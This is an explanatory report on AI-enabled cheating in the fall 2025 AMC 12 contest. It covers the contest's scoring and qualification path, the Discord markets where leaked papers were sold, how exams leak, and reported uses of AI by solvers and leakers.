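# AI-enabled cheating in the AMC 12 mathematics contest

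## What is the AMC 12, and what depends on its score?

The AMC 12 is a mathematics contest for students in grade 12 and below. It is one of the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), run since 1950 by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), a society of mathematicians and teachers. Schools and other sites in the United States and Canada give it every November, and partner organisations give it abroad. A high score is the usual first step towards the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Entrants also cite their scores in college applications. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026), a February article in the US news site The Free Press, reported that cheating had become entrenched in the fall 2025 contest.

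Entrants have 75 minutes to answer 25 multiple-choice questions. According to the MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions* page, the contest covers all high-school mathematics before calculus, including trigonometry, advanced algebra and advanced geometry. The AMC 10, an easier contest with the same length and format, is open only to students in grade 10 and below and omits the advanced topics. Each contest has an A version and a B version, held on different days. In fall 2025 the A versions were on 5 November and the B versions on 13 November, according to *AMC 10*, a results page from the tutoring firm Areteem. A student may take both versions of the AMC 12, or the AMC 10 on one date and the AMC 12 on the other, but not two contests on the same day.

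The MAA writes the exam, and the schools, universities, tutoring centres and maths clubs with their own premises that host it are responsible for supervision. An adult called the competition manager registers each site, receives the exam and supervises the room. The MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025) bars parents of entrants from registering a site and lists a price of $3 per entrant, plus a registration fee. The manager chooses whether entrants take the exam on paper or on screen. Entrants may have pencils, scratch paper, a ruler, a compass and an eraser, and the manager is supposed to collect every phone and smartwatch before the exam starts.

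The MAA says more than 300,000 students in over 30 countries take part in its AMC contests each year. That total includes all the contests, even the AMC 8 for middle-school students, so considerably fewer take the AMC 12.

### Scoring

A right answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns nothing, for a maximum of 150. These values come from the AoPS Wiki, which belongs to Art of Problem Solving, the online maths school whose forums are the main meeting place for contest students. Official cutoffs (the lowest scores that earn an invitation or an award) are consistent with these values, since many end in a half point, which only blanks can produce.

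The credit for a blank answer discourages guessing. Each question has five options, so a blind guess earns 1.2 points on average, less than the 1.5 for a blank. An entrant who can rule out one option breaks even on average by guessing among the other four.

The highest possible scores are far apart. Answering all 25 questions correctly gives 150. The next score down is 145.5, which requires 24 right answers (24 × 6 = 144) and one blank. If the last answer is wrong instead of blank, the score is 144. With 23 right, the best possible total is 141.

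These gaps matter for the Distinguished Honor Roll, the MAA's award for very high scorers. The MAA's *2012 AMC 10 A Statistics* defines it as approximately the top 1%. Areteem's *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards* lists it under a newer name, the Honor Roll of Distinction, above a "Distinction" award for the top 5%. Random Math's *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released* gives the fall 2025 cutoffs for the top award as 150 on the 12A, where a single blank was enough to miss the award, and 145.5 on the 12B.

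### From the AMC 12 to the Olympiad team

A good score first earns a student an invitation to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Under its policies, the MAA invites at least the top 5% of scorers on each version of the AMC 12 and at least the top 2.5% on the AMC 10. A student needs to reach the cutoff on only one paper. The MAA sets the cutoffs after seeing the scores and does not change them after announcing them.

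Dean Ballard, who coaches the maths team at Lakeside School in Seattle and has supervised these contests for decades, told Tatler, the school's student newspaper, that the MAA used to fix the qualifying score in advance. Everyone above 100 points went through. Later, he said, it aimed for a set number of qualifiers, and now it uses a percentage. This change matters for judging the harm from cheating. A dishonest entrant who qualifies under a fixed score takes nobody else's place at this stage, but a percentage cutoff depends on everyone's scores, so enough dishonest scores above it will push it up and shut out honest entrants just below. The percentages are minimums ("at least"), so the MAA can invite more people than they require.

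The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless, and the MAA calls the questions "much more difficult" than those on the AMC. In 2026 the main date was 5 February and the alternate was 11 February, according to the MAA's *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available*. A student may take the exam on only one of the two dates, usually at the site where they took the AMC.

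Roughly 5,500 students took the AIME in 2026, a number inferred from two rounded figures. The MAA planned for approximately 600 students at the next stage, and its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) describes those selected as about the top 11% of participants. Qualifiers are spread unevenly across the country's schools. At Lakeside, about 50 students enter the AMC each year and roughly 30 have reached the AIME in recent years, as Tatler reports from Ballard. A change in the cutoff affects a school like that far more than one where no student scores near it.

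Two national olympiads follow the AIME: the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) for students who qualify through the AMC 12, and the USA Junior Mathematical Olympiad (USAJMO) for those who qualify through the AMC 10. Entrants write full proofs, rather than multiple-choice or short answers, for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The MAA's general policies list about 500 places a year across the two olympiads, somewhat below the 2026 figure. An older MAA page split the places into about 270 for the USAMO and 230 for the USAJMO.

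About 60 of the best then go to the Mathematical Olympiad Program, a summer training camp, where they begin a further series of tests to select the six-member US team for the IMO. The US teams for the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the Romanian Master of Mathematics, two other international contests, also come from the camp. Students abroad can qualify for the AIME, but only students at schools in the United States or Canada can take the olympiads, and only US citizens and permanent residents can join the camp and the teams.

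Nearly all students who reach the AIME or the olympiads start with the AMC 10 or 12. The one alternative is through Art of Problem Solving, which runs the USA Mathematical Talent Search. Students can earn an AIME invitation through that contest without an AMC score, and Art of Problem Solving may nominate a small number of extra students for the olympiads.

### How much the AMC score counts later on

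The AMC score does not drop out of the calculation once a student has reached the AIME. The MAA chooses olympiad entrants by an index that combines both results, and it has recently changed the weights. In the 2025 cycle, according to the MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025), the formula was:

Index = AMC score + 10 × AIME score

For 2026 the MAA doubled the weight of the AIME:

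Index = AMC score + 20 × AIME score

Suppose one entrant scores a perfect 150 on the AMC 12 and solves 8 AIME questions, and another scores 120 and solves 11. Under the old formula they tie at 230 (150 + 80 and 120 + 110). The first entrant's 30 extra AMC points, the value of five right answers in place of five wrong ones, are worth three AIME questions. Under the new formula, the first entrant has 310 and the second 340. Thirty AMC points are now worth only one and a half AIME questions, so the first entrant would have to solve 10 to get ahead.

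The MAA's general policies page still gives the old formula for the index, the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score, and so does Tatler. But the Tatler article also mentions two students who reported an index of 378 in the 2026 selection. The old formula cannot give more than 300, so the new one must have applied.

The old weighting made a perfect AMC score seem almost a guarantee of qualifying. *The Winding Path of Mathematics*, an article about the change in the student newspaper CHS Globe, quotes a senior who had scored 150 the year before and remembered thinking there was "almost no way I cannot qualify". The student did not review for the AIME, later regretted it, and thought the new weighting was "pretty good".

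The change makes points gained by cheating only on the AMC 12 count for less toward olympiad qualification. It does not affect AIME invitations, which still depend only on the AMC score. The olympiad cutoff can also vary by test version, because the MAA may set separate cutoffs where score distributions differ significantly.

### College admissions

Large numbers of students would more likely cheat on the AMC to improve their college applications than to make the IMO team, which takes only six students a year. An applicant can report an AMC score, or just having qualified for the AIME, without doing well in a later round.

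How much universities care is harder to establish. El Estoque's *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026), from a California student newspaper, states that prestigious universities such as MIT give these competitions significant weight, but it quotes no admissions officer. It does quote Manish Mishra, co-founder of Random Math, a maths school in Cupertino, who wants admissions committees to screen for cheats by checking applicants' AIME and olympiad results and their record in better-guarded contests. That would flag a student who got a perfect AMC score and then did much worse under closer supervision, but it would also flag some honest students, since the later rounds are much harder and a good multiple-choice solver may never have learned to write a proof.

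Tutoring firms, which have courses to sell, make stronger claims about the value of a score. Tatler collected several. The Ivy League Education Center, which specialises in competition mathematics, promises that good AMC scores "will greatly enhance admission opportunities" at elite colleges. The Areteem Institute wrote in a 2023 open letter to the MAA that qualifying for the AIME can set one applicant apart from another. Another marketing passage advises students aiming for Caltech or MIT to give the AMC as much attention as the SAT, the standard US admissions test, and calls the AMC more important. These claims are good evidence of what families hear, though not of what admissions offices do, and a family that believes them has a reason to want the score whether or not the claims are true. One Lakeside student who missed the 2025 AIME cutoff by one question told Tatler that the whole series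 had started to seem pointless, "especially for college applications".

The MAA told Tatler that it "does not recommend or endorse AMC scores as sole indicators" of mathematical talent, or as the sole basis for academic placement or selection. That position still allows colleges to consider the score alongside grades, essays and other tests.

The MAA has also expected outsiders to take an interest in scores. In its policies, it reserves the right to confirm that scores students or parents report to third parties match its records. An undated page on its site offered colleges and other educational institutions mailing lists with the names, addresses and competition scores of AMC 10 and AMC 12 entrants who had agreed to third-party contact.

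## What did reporters find about the fall 2025 contest?

Most of the public evidence about cheating in the fall 2025 contest comes from two publications. The Free Press published Javeri's article on 4 February 2026. On 10 February, Tatler, the Lakeside School newspaper, published *Solutions for Sale*, the first part of an investigation its reporter had begun in May 2025. The second part followed after that spring's olympiads.

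Javeri's main claim is that copies of the exams were openly for sale before students sat them. Sellers used the Chinese social network RedNote and the Chinese messaging app WeChat, and in the United States the chat service Discord and the forum site Reddit. Thieves had stolen AMC papers before, but Javeri described the earlier leaks as a few copies passed from hand to hand the day before the contest. In fall 2025, according to Javeri, people in elite American maths circles came to fear that cheating threatened "the very existence" of the country's most prestigious contests.

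All of this comes from the article's opening, the only part that is free to read. The opening names no seller, buyer or coach, and does not explain how anyone confirmed that the papers on sale were genuine. Two more of Javeri's claims are public because Tatler quoted them. Javeri claimed that AI tools can solve a stolen exam instantly, so sellers can include the answers, and that perfect scores on the 12A had multiplied since 2022.

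The Free Press describes Javeri as a member of non-profit boards in public policy and education, and a former startup and financial services executive. It lists no other articles by Javeri. None of this counts against the reporting, but the claim about open sales needs support from someone who saw the papers being sold.

### Inside the Discord servers

In May 2025, a student tipped off Tatler, Lakeside's student newspaper, about a cheating ring of around 300 people on a Discord server, a group with its own chat channels. A student reporter joined a similar server and read messages as they arrived. By February 2026, the newspaper had reviewed more than 300 messages and dozens of images, and had interviewed three sellers who helped run at least 10 servers, each with 30 to 600 members. Because the work began six months before the fall contest, the reporter could watch the market develop and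 did not have to reconstruct everything afterwards.

Tatler's *SAT and AP exam answers sold nationwide*, a later investigation of other exams, reports that the newspaper saved full copies of Discord pages, including the exact time of each message, so a seller could not erase the record by deleting a post. The monitoring for that article also began in May 2025. The two AMC articles do not mention whether the reporter saved the contest messages in the same way.

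Sellers advertised their servers in YouTube Shorts and in maths communities on Reddit. The servers listed items for sale, each with a contest, a delivery window and a price. Some sellers offered only answer keys, while others promised full solutions by former olympiad contestants. Sellers took pre-orders from late September through October and often raised their prices as the contest approached. They fought over customers, and some published rivals' personal information. One reassured buyers that sellers were "relatively unknown by the authorities".

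Tatler reported that leaked tests circulated on these servers "weeks before" the contest, but its more detailed evidence suggests that they appeared much later. Some sellers wrote that they got the exam one or two days early by registering as maths circles, and the one AMC file that Tatler authenticated dates from the day before the contest. Sellers did take pre-orders weeks early, but many of those customers were probably paying for an exam that the seller did not yet have.

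### A genuine copy of the 12A

Advertisements alone are poor evidence that sellers had the real exam, because some sellers never delivered. Tatler reviewed three cases in which buyers paid hundreds of dollars for solutions they did not receive.

The newspaper's strongest evidence, which does not depend on a seller's word, is a file its reporter obtained in December 2025. Someone had uploaded it to a private channel on one of the servers, and after the contest the channel became visible to every member, including people who joined later. Tatler verified that the file contained the AMC 12A problems with solutions and that the message carrying it was posted a full day before the contest. The 12A took place on 5 November, so at least one person had the problems and solutions by 4 November.

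The article does not explain how the reporter checked the problems or the timestamp, and it names no outside expert who examined the file. Comparing the problems would not have been difficult, because the contest was over and Lakeside had given the AMC 12 on paper. After a later leak, Danny Shi, a University of Washington mathematician who directed the Washington State site for the 2026 olympiads, helped the newspaper, Tatler, verify Discord messages that contained the olympiad problems. That is some reason to trust the reporter's handling of this kind of evidence, even though Shi checked material from a different exam.

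It is unclear how far the 12A file had spread by the morning of the contest. The channel was still private then, and Tatler doesn't report how many people could enter it, any of whom could have forwarded the file. The reporter also reviewed two exchanges in which people posted files labelled as AMC materials before the contest, and saw other files leak into channels with hundreds of anonymous members. These observations suggest wider circulation, but the labels don't prove what the files contained. Tatler reports matching only the 12A file to a real exam and describes no verified early copy of the 12B.

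Neither article includes an interview with a buyer. *Solutions for Sale* opens with a Bay Area student who receives a file the night before the AMC, recognises the problems the next day and later qualifies for the USAMO. In the next paragraph, the reporter discloses that the scene is a composite built from message logs and files. It illustrates how the scheme could work, but it is not a documented case of a student cheating their way to the olympiad. The closest thing to testimony is the reviews buyers left on the servers, with photographs of their scores.

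Dean Ballard, the Lakeside coach, told Tatler that he knew of no cheating by the school's students and had seen no evidence of it "certainly at this scale, near Lakeside". A coach is unlikely to notice a private purchase made the night before, so his experience is weak evidence of how common such purchases were.

### How large was the market?

A full set of solutions to one AMC exam cost $200 to $400 in November 2025, based on 16 advertisements and transactions that Tatler reviewed. Some deals had taken place in private channels that sellers later opened to the whole server. Prices for the AIME and the olympiads ranged from $500 to tens of thousands of dollars, according to messages in four servers. Sixteen is a small sample, and asking prices may be higher than what buyers paid, but these figures are closer to direct observation than the newspaper's estimates of the whole market.

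The first article estimates that at least 60 high-school and college students regularly sell AMC problems and solutions. In the second, Tatler counts 3,233 unique members across 27 servers devoted to cheating and estimates the market's volume at $300,000 or more.

The newspaper reached the dollar figure by counting reviews in which buyers had posted photographs of successful scores and multiplying them by the prices of the products reviewed. Ten reviews of a $300 solution set, for example, would add $3,000 to the total. The result could be too low, because many buyers would not want to advertise that they had cheated. It could also be too high, because a seller can invent reviews or reuse a photograph of a good score, and a customer who got a discount paid less than the listed price. Tatler does not publish the number of reviews, the prices it used or the period the total covers, so outsiders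 cannot repeat the calculation.

The larger problem with using the $300,000 estimate for the AMC 12 is that it covers sales of "multiple nationally-administered academic tests" on at least 30 servers. If every sale had been an AMC solution set at $200 to $400, the total would represent 750 to 1,500 sets. But the Tatler investigation of other exams found sellers who had charged between $2,000 and $7,500 for the ACT, a college admissions test that competes with the SAT. At those prices, 40 to 150 sales would bring in the same amount. Without a breakdown by exam, the AMC 12 could account for most of the total or a small part of it.

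The membership count is also neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of students who cheated. The 3,233 members equal about 16% of the 20,438 students who took the first AMC 12 of the fall, but that percentage is a poor estimate of the share who cheated. Tatler took the student count from Educational Vistas, a company that handles computer-based testing and data analysis for the MAA. Some members may have wanted other exams, had more than one account, or joined only to look. Tatler's own reporter was in such servers, and in April 2026 a seller warned customers that investigators from the College Board, which runs the SAT, had joined too. Students could also get the paper from a friend or buy it on another platform without joining a Discord server.

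The number of sellers is also somewhat uncertain. The first article reports at least 60, but the second says the first exposed how "nearly two dozen cheaters" leaked the AMC 10 and 12 solutions, a figure that does not appear in the first article. Both numbers could be right if about two dozen people obtained the papers and the rest resold them, but Tatler does not make that distinction. The number of people with their own access to the exam may be well below the number selling it.

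The second article's reasoning about the 2026 olympiads also has a gap. The reporter found that the problems had spread to at least eight platforms within 30 minutes of the start, and concluded that a contestant with a phone or smartwatch could have seen them several hours before the exam. This would make sense for a contestant who started much later than the first group, but the article doesn't say that it means this. Gaps like this are a reason to give more weight to the files and messages the reporter saw than to the broader conclusions.

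### Has anyone else confirmed the sales?

The two investigations only partly support each other. Both Javeri and Tatler reported sales on Discord. On Reddit, Tatler's student reporter found invitations to cheating servers, while Javeri reported that exams were for sale there. Tatler's AMC articles offer no evidence of their own about RedNote or WeChat. They also show that advertising on Discord was easy to find but that sellers often made the deals and delivered the files in private, so "openly for sale" needs some qualification, at least on Discord.

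The most useful confirmation comes from Kristin Morris, the MAA's director of marketing and communications. She told Tatler that the association had received reports of cheating, including some about Discord, and that its reviews had "identified confirmed violations". An organiser has little reason to exaggerate cheating in its own contests, so this is good evidence that some of the reports were well founded. Morris would not give the number of cases, and in her statement she did not name the contests involved or say whether the offenders had bought papers.

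Other accounts repeat the allegation with little added evidence. An anonymous student who runs a campaign for tighter security told El Estoque about online groups that distribute leaks, but was repeating rumours about who belonged to them. The Saratoga Falcon, another California student newspaper, reported that most AMC 10 and 12 exams of the past five years had leaked to some extent, but gave no source. A petition of 28 December 2025, *Stop cheating in MAA competitions*, alleged that papers often circulate days early and that people sell authentic tests on social media. It had 34 signatures and no supporting documents.

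A few of these accounts concern RedNote, where the evidence is weakest. In an undated petition, *Immediate actions to uphold the integrity of AMC/AIME/USAMO Competitions*, the organisers reported leaks on Discord and RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese) and described finding pictures of AMC 8 questions with price tags attached. In *Math Contests in Decline?*, an essay on a personal website, michael-hldr wrote that teachers often sell questions and answers on RedNote, and recalled once getting a friend request on Discord from a seller's account. This was a first-hand encounter with a seller, but not with a stolen exam. All these writers could have picked up the same stories from the same forums, so the number of accounts adds less weight than it seems to.

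No major US newspaper appears to have independently investigated the fall 2025 sales. The closest report from a national newspaper comes from Singapore and concerns the AMC 8. *Answers to 2026 top-tier US maths test popular among Singapore students leaked* (Diviyadhaarshini, 2026), published in The Straits Times, reported that answers to the January 2026 exam were on sale on several Chinese e-commerce sites and at least one social media platform. The Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao had obtained a screenshot of one listing, priced at 100 yuan (about $14). It was unclear when the answers went on sale. The testing period ran from 22 to 30 January, so answers posted on the last day would have been far less useful than answers posted before testing began.

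Zhou Xiuping, who organises the AMC 8 in Singapore and most of South-east Asia, told Lianhe Zaobao that answers had also leaked in earlier years. Organisers had made small changes in each region to limit the damage, such as reordering the answer options, but Zhou said it was still difficult to stop leaks completely. Zhou's account makes Javeri's claim about Chinese platforms more plausible, but it does not establish that anyone sold the AMC 12 there in November.

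A week before The Free Press published its article, The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026) reported warnings from tutors and testing experts that websites in China were selling SAT questions. So there was a market for stolen admissions tests in the same period, but this article, too, was about an exam other than the AMC 12.

The fall 2025 findings have not yet had the outside scrutiny that the 2023 AMC 12A leak received. Tatler's *Scandal how various organizations leaked America's biggest math test* covered that leak, and a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation confirmed that materials from that year's contest had circulated in China.

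## How does a contest paper get out early?

The MAA has to give the whole AMC 12 to people it does not employ, at well over a thousand sites, some time before the contest starts. How easily a copy can leak depends largely on how long these people hold the exam beforehand and on whom the MAA trusts with it.

### From sealed parcels to downloads

When the exam came by post, the contest manager could not open the package before contest day under the MAA's *Teachers' Manual* (2009), and had to certify on a signed form that it had stayed shut until the last hour before the start. A manager willing to open it early could also sign a false form. In Tatler's *Solutions for Sale*, Dean Ballard, the Lakeside coach, recalls that proctors used to receive the exam weeks ahead, which gave teachers and students ample opportunity to look at the problems.

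Ballard says that in the 2010s the MAA began releasing exams only a few days to a few hours before the contest. But the MAA apparently still shipped packages until 2022, when its *AMC Announcement for the 2022-23 Competition Cycle* advertised the end of shipping as one benefit of a new online platform. Since then, managers have either downloaded the exam to print or had students take it on screen. Only Braille copies are still mailed.

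Even with the platform, managers still received the 12A about a week before the contest in fall 2023, Tatler reported at the time. After that exam leaked, the MAA held back the 12B until the day before. It kept the one-day lead time in fall 2024, according to its hosting guide (MAA, 2024), and in fall 2025.

In fall 2025, most managers could open the 12A exam on 4 November and the 12B on 12 November. The same rule applied to schools, universities, learning centres and maths circles, provided they had paid. The only exception in the MAA's manual was for large sites, which could apply for an extra day to print. That would have let them open the 12A on 3 November. The manual sets no threshold for "large".

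Students taking the contest on screen needed a passcode to unlock the exam, and managers were supposed to withhold the passcode until everyone was ready to begin. But the MAA's 2025 hosting guide recommended that these sites also print a few booklets in case a device failed (MAA, 2025). Even a site that planned to run the whole contest on laptops could therefore have the printable exam a day ahead, like other sites.

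The timing of the 12A file that Tatler authenticated fits both the general release on 4 November and the earlier release to large sites, so it does not show what kind of site the file came from. The sellers who said they registered as large maths circles believed that other sites had to wait until a few hours before the contest, but every site had a day. A big circle might have obtained the extra day, but sellers also have an interest in making ordinary access sound special.

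### One manager is enough

According to figures from the MAA's testing contractor that Tatler cites, 1,840 schools took part in the first AMC 12 of fall 2025. With that many copies in circulation, even very high average honesty gives poor protection. Suppose each school has one manager, and each manager independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the exam on. The chance that at least one does so is

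1 − (0.999)^1,840 ≈ 84%

Even if the risk per manager is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 17%. Nobody has measured the real rate, so both rates here are only illustrations. The number of people with access is probably higher than 1,840, since colleagues may help with the printing and the MAA keeps overseas results out of its system. After the 2023 leak, Ballard told Tatler that the chance of one was "an unavoidable part of this exam".

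The person who leaks the exam need not be a real manager. Tatler's *Losing Meaning*, the second part of its investigation, reports that sellers registered as proctors and got past the MAA's verification. The anonymous student campaigner who spoke to El Estoque had heard rumours of students with their own proctor accounts. For 2025 the MAA added a second login check whenever a manager signs in on a new device. This makes a stolen password less useful, but it does not stop an impostor whose account the MAA has approved.

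### Sixteen hours for a 75-minute exam

An entrant can also learn the problems from someone who has already sat the contest, because sites may start at any time between 8:00 a.m. and 11:59 p.m. Eastern on the official date. For the 12B on 13 November 2025, Wake Forest University's *American Mathematical Competitions 10 and 12* (2025) lists a sitting from 1:00 to 3:00 p.m. in North Carolina. Brown University's *MAA AMC Competitions (2025–2026)* (2025) lists one at 4:30 p.m. in Rhode Island, an hour and a half after the first was due to end. Both timetables were ordinary and within the rules, and there is no suggestion that anyone at either university cheated. The gap between an early morning sitting and an evening one would be far longer.

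A long window lets schools in different time zones and with different timetables take part. A California school that waits until lessons end at 3:00 p.m. starts the contest at 6:00 p.m. Eastern, ten hours after the first sites could begin. The MAA tries to prevent leaks between sittings by forbidding any discussion of the problems until 8:00 a.m. Eastern the next day, under threat of disqualification.

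The rules on booklets have tightened since the postal era. In 2009 students could take their booklets home on the day of the contest, whereas managers now have to keep them until the following morning. Scheduling is looser, however. In 2009 all the students at a school had to sit the contest at the same time, but a manager may now split them into groups that take the same exam at different hours of the same day, although the MAA's *Information Overview* (2023) "strongly encourages" a single sitting.

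The Saratoga Falcon mentions the simplest kind of leak, in which a student gives the answers to a friend who is taking the test later. Tatler reports that sellers also obtained questions from photographs taken secretly during the exam. Neither newspaper documents a case from the fall 2025 AMC 12, so the scale is unknown. Releasing the exam later would not prevent these leaks, because the students who take it early receive it legitimately.

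### Do overseas students sit it first?

There is little evidence for a common story among contest students that entrants abroad take the exam early and send it to the United States. El Estoque's anonymous student had heard it as a rumour. In 2023 Tatler described small-scale cheating across time differences as an "urban legend".

The written rules do not allow an early sitting. Licensed partners run the contest outside North America, and the MAA requires their students to take it "at the same time as students in the US". If that means within the same window, the time difference makes the rumour less plausible in East Asia. The window for the 12A opened at 9:00 p.m. on 5 November in Beijing and Singapore, and closed just before 1:00 p.m. the next day. A partner that preferred a morning sitting would have held it on 6 November, when it was already evening in New York and many American students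 had finished. Information would then be more likely to travel from the United States to Asia.

The testing window opened at 1:00 p.m. in London, so a British school could follow the rules, give the contest that afternoon, and finish before most Americans had begun.

An overseas partner could also leak the exam without testing anyone early, because it too must receive the problems in advance. The MAA's public policies give no release time for partners. Diviyadhaarshini reported that about 2,000 students in Singapore alone had registered for the AMC 10 and 12 in November 2025. Overseas leaks are therefore plausible, and there is good evidence that contest material has circulated in China, but nobody has publicly traced a copy of the fall 2025 AMC 12 to a foreign sitting.

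### Who could register a site?

Home schools could not host the contest. At any other site, a new manager created an account with a work email address and picked an institution from a list or added one. According to the *Competition Manager Registration Guide* (2025), the MAA then asked for documents and aimed to finish its checks within three days of receiving them. For the fall 2025 contest, new managers had to register by 15 October, three weeks before the 12A, to leave time for vetting (MAA, 2025). Returning managers had until 28 October.

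What a host had to prove depended on its type. The MAA's *AMC Policies*, as they stood in May 2024, set these requirements:

- A school or university needed an institutional email address and a website.
- A maths circle, a club where students meet to work on problems, had to be registered with the American Institute of Mathematics and appear on the institute's website. It also had to supply its own website and a contact at the place where the exam would be held.
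- A learning centre, such as a tutoring firm, needed a website and a valid tax form.

The conditions for schools and circles were the same in May 2026, so they very probably applied in fall 2025. The conditions for learning centres that fall are less certain. At some point in the two years before May 2026, perhaps after the contest, the MAA also began requiring them to provide a commercial lease, a business licence and a letter from the owner or director confirming who the manager was and that the exam would take place in person.

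The sellers whose messages Tatler read mostly claimed to have got tests through schools and maths circles. One cited "my parent's accredited high school" and a wide range of contacts. Tatler could not establish whether the parent ran a real school or had helped by registering a false one. Sellers also talked about bribing school and test officials or posing as them.

The maths-circle claim is hard to reconcile with the rules, since a circle missing from the institute's list should have failed the check. The sellers may have controlled a listed circle, the MAA may have let an unlisted one through, or the sellers may have invented the story. Tatler does not identify any fraudulent site that the MAA approved.

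Many campaigners instead blamed private hosts. *Immediate actions to uphold the integrity of AMC/AIME/USAMO Competitions*, which Tatler dates to 2024, attributed the leaks mainly to private institutions that the MAA had not properly vetted, and asked the MAA to let only high schools and universities host the contests. That rule would have excluded the maths circles that some sellers said they used, but it would not have stopped the seller who cited a parent's high school, if that account was true.

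A new site paid a registration fee of $55 or $75, depending on the date, plus $30 for ten entrants. A single sale of solutions at the prices Tatler recorded that November would have covered a dishonest applicant's costs.

### Leaks before 2025

Until 2020, most reported cheating was local, according to Tatler, which drew on other school newspapers, a blog by the mathematician and AMC proctor Japheth Wood, and The Wall Street Journal. Typically, a proctor or tutor was careless or helped particular students. This could spoil the results at one school or tutoring centre without affecting many others.

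The leak of November 2023 was much larger, and it became public before the contest. On 4 November, four days before the 12A, a user of the Art of Problem Solving forums posted questions supposedly from a mock contest and asked for help. Within hours, a student had shown the problems to a competition manager, who confirmed that they were genuine. Tatler reported that hundreds of people had already seen them, and El Estoque later wrote that thousands of students had circulated the exams. Copies also appeared on WeChat and RedNote. On the day of the contest, someone posted a video of all the problems and solutions before many students had started.

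Honest students and teachers knew about the leak in time to object. *Integrity Issue Concerning Leaked AMC 10/12A 2023 Exam* (2023), a petition that was created on the day the problems surfaced and eventually gathered 4,563 signatures, asked the MAA to send every site a revised exam. The MAA went ahead with the original. According to The Stuyvesant Spectator's *Stuyvesant Cancels Administration of the AMC 10A and AMC 12A*, the leaked questions and answers exactly matched the exam that proctors handed out, and the New York high school canceled its sitting. Ballard had some sympathy for the MAA, because it had very little time to write a replacement and moving the date would have caused other problems.

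The MAA announced that it had traced the leak to one test site, disqualified the site for the cycle and banned it from hosting again (*Competition Updates*, 2024). It also promised to restructure distribution in the US and abroad. Later press accounts link the leak to China, where the material spread widely, but the MAA did not disclose the site's country.

In 2024 the MAA confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that papers at every level of its contests had appeared online hours or days early.

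### From one leak to many sellers

Tatler somewhat overstates a real difference between 2023, which it treats as a single leak, and 2024 and 2025, when it describes the cheating as an organised trade with "countless" sources. People were already selling the exam in 2023. Areteem's *Open Letter to the AMC Office at the MAA* (2023), written the day after the 12A, complained that problem sets had been sold on social media as well as shared. Tatler had also reported prices of up to hundreds of dollars that year, and advance orders for the 12B after the 12A leaked. Many of the sellers in 2025 may have been reselling the same few copies.

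The clearer difference is how the exam spread. In 2023, much of the copying was free and on forums that honest contestants read, so they recognised the leak and raised the alarm days before the contest. In 2025, buyers on Discord had paid hundreds of dollars for private copies and would be disqualified if discovered, so they had little reason to show the file to a competition manager.

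## What did AI change?

A seller with a stolen paper still needs the answers, and Javeri's article links AI to this step. Javeri writes that a stolen exam "can be instantly solved" and sold with its answers. The article's subheading says that few students used to get perfect scores on the AMC 12 and continues, "Then AI came along," which implies that AI caused cheating to grow. The claim about what AI models can do is nearly right, but the evidence that AI caused the growth is much weaker.

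AI could help someone cheat by solving a stolen paper in advance, answering questions for an entrant during the contest, or retyping leaked problems to make them easier to pass on. Reporters have found some evidence that AI was used to solve problems in advance, and one case of retyping, but no confirmed case of AI help during the AMC 12.

### Solving the paper in advance

The evidence that AI helped solve stolen AMC papers comes from the sellers. In messages that Tatler reviewed, they said they paid former USAMO and IMO qualifiers, often university students, to solve the 25 problems, and that these solvers often used generative AI. The newspaper does not report how many messages mentioned AI, which models the solvers used, or how much of the work the models did.

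Sellers' messages are generally unreliable, but this seller's admission that a chatbot did part of the work is fairly believable. A seller charging $300 for an olympiad contestant's work gains little by telling people that.

Tatler does not report who wrote the solutions in the 12A file it authenticated or whether they used AI, so the file does not show what AI changed. Javeri's phrase "instantly solved" suggests that a seller no longer needs a mathematician, but the sellers in Tatler's investigation were still paying for one in fall 2025.

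### Help during the contest

An entrant with a hidden phone can now get answers from an AI model instead of another person. But the published accounts of the fall 2025 AMC 12 don't document anyone doing this in the exam room. None of the methods that El Estoque describes involves AI. The Saratoga Falcon blames "the rise of AI and online answers" for more cheating in olympiads generally, but its AI example is from an online programming contest.

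The nearest case comes from the 2026 olympiads. Danny Shi, the Washington site director, told Tatler that students at some other sites had copied problems, photographed them in the bathroom and sent them to "someone else". The recipient could have given them to a model, but Shi did not mention AI.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has used AI to cheat on the AMC 12. A student who asks a model for an answer leaves no messages on a Discord server for a reporter to find, and the MAA does not publish its disciplinary cases. Supervision at the test site matters more than the model's ability, because the student has to get each question out of the room and the answer back in.

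### The copy made with Claude

The only leak that Tatler linked to a named model came from the 2026 olympiads, four months after the AMC 12. Twenty minutes after the USAMO and USAJMO began, the problems from both exams were on at least two Discord servers. Shi compared the leaked versions with the real papers and noticed differences in the typesetting, which suggested that someone had reproduced the problems. Tatler reports verifying that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generated at least one of the leaked versions, but it does not explain how it checked.

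The leaked documents contained the problems, so someone most likely gave Claude a photograph or a rough copy and got back a clean page. Tatler does not report that Claude solved the problems or that any contestant received solutions. A person could have typed out the problems without much trouble, so AI probably saved a few minutes. That could matter during a live exam, but the leak was possible because someone got the problems out of the room.

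### From ten right answers to nearly all

When AI companies first reported AMC scores, their models scored poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 60 out of 150 on the 2022 AMC 12 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, a 30. On the easier AMC 10, GPT-4 scored 30 and GPT-3.5 scored 36.

Leaving the whole paper blank earns 37.5 points, and guessing every answer at random earns 30 on average. GPT-3.5 therefore did no better than chance on the AMC 12, and neither did GPT-4 on the AMC 10. All four scores are multiples of six, which is consistent with the models answering every question. If they did, GPT-4 got 10 of the 25 AMC 12 questions right. OpenAI placed GPT-4's AMC 12 score between the 45th and 66th percentiles of human entrants, but warned that these percentiles were extrapolated and very uncertain.

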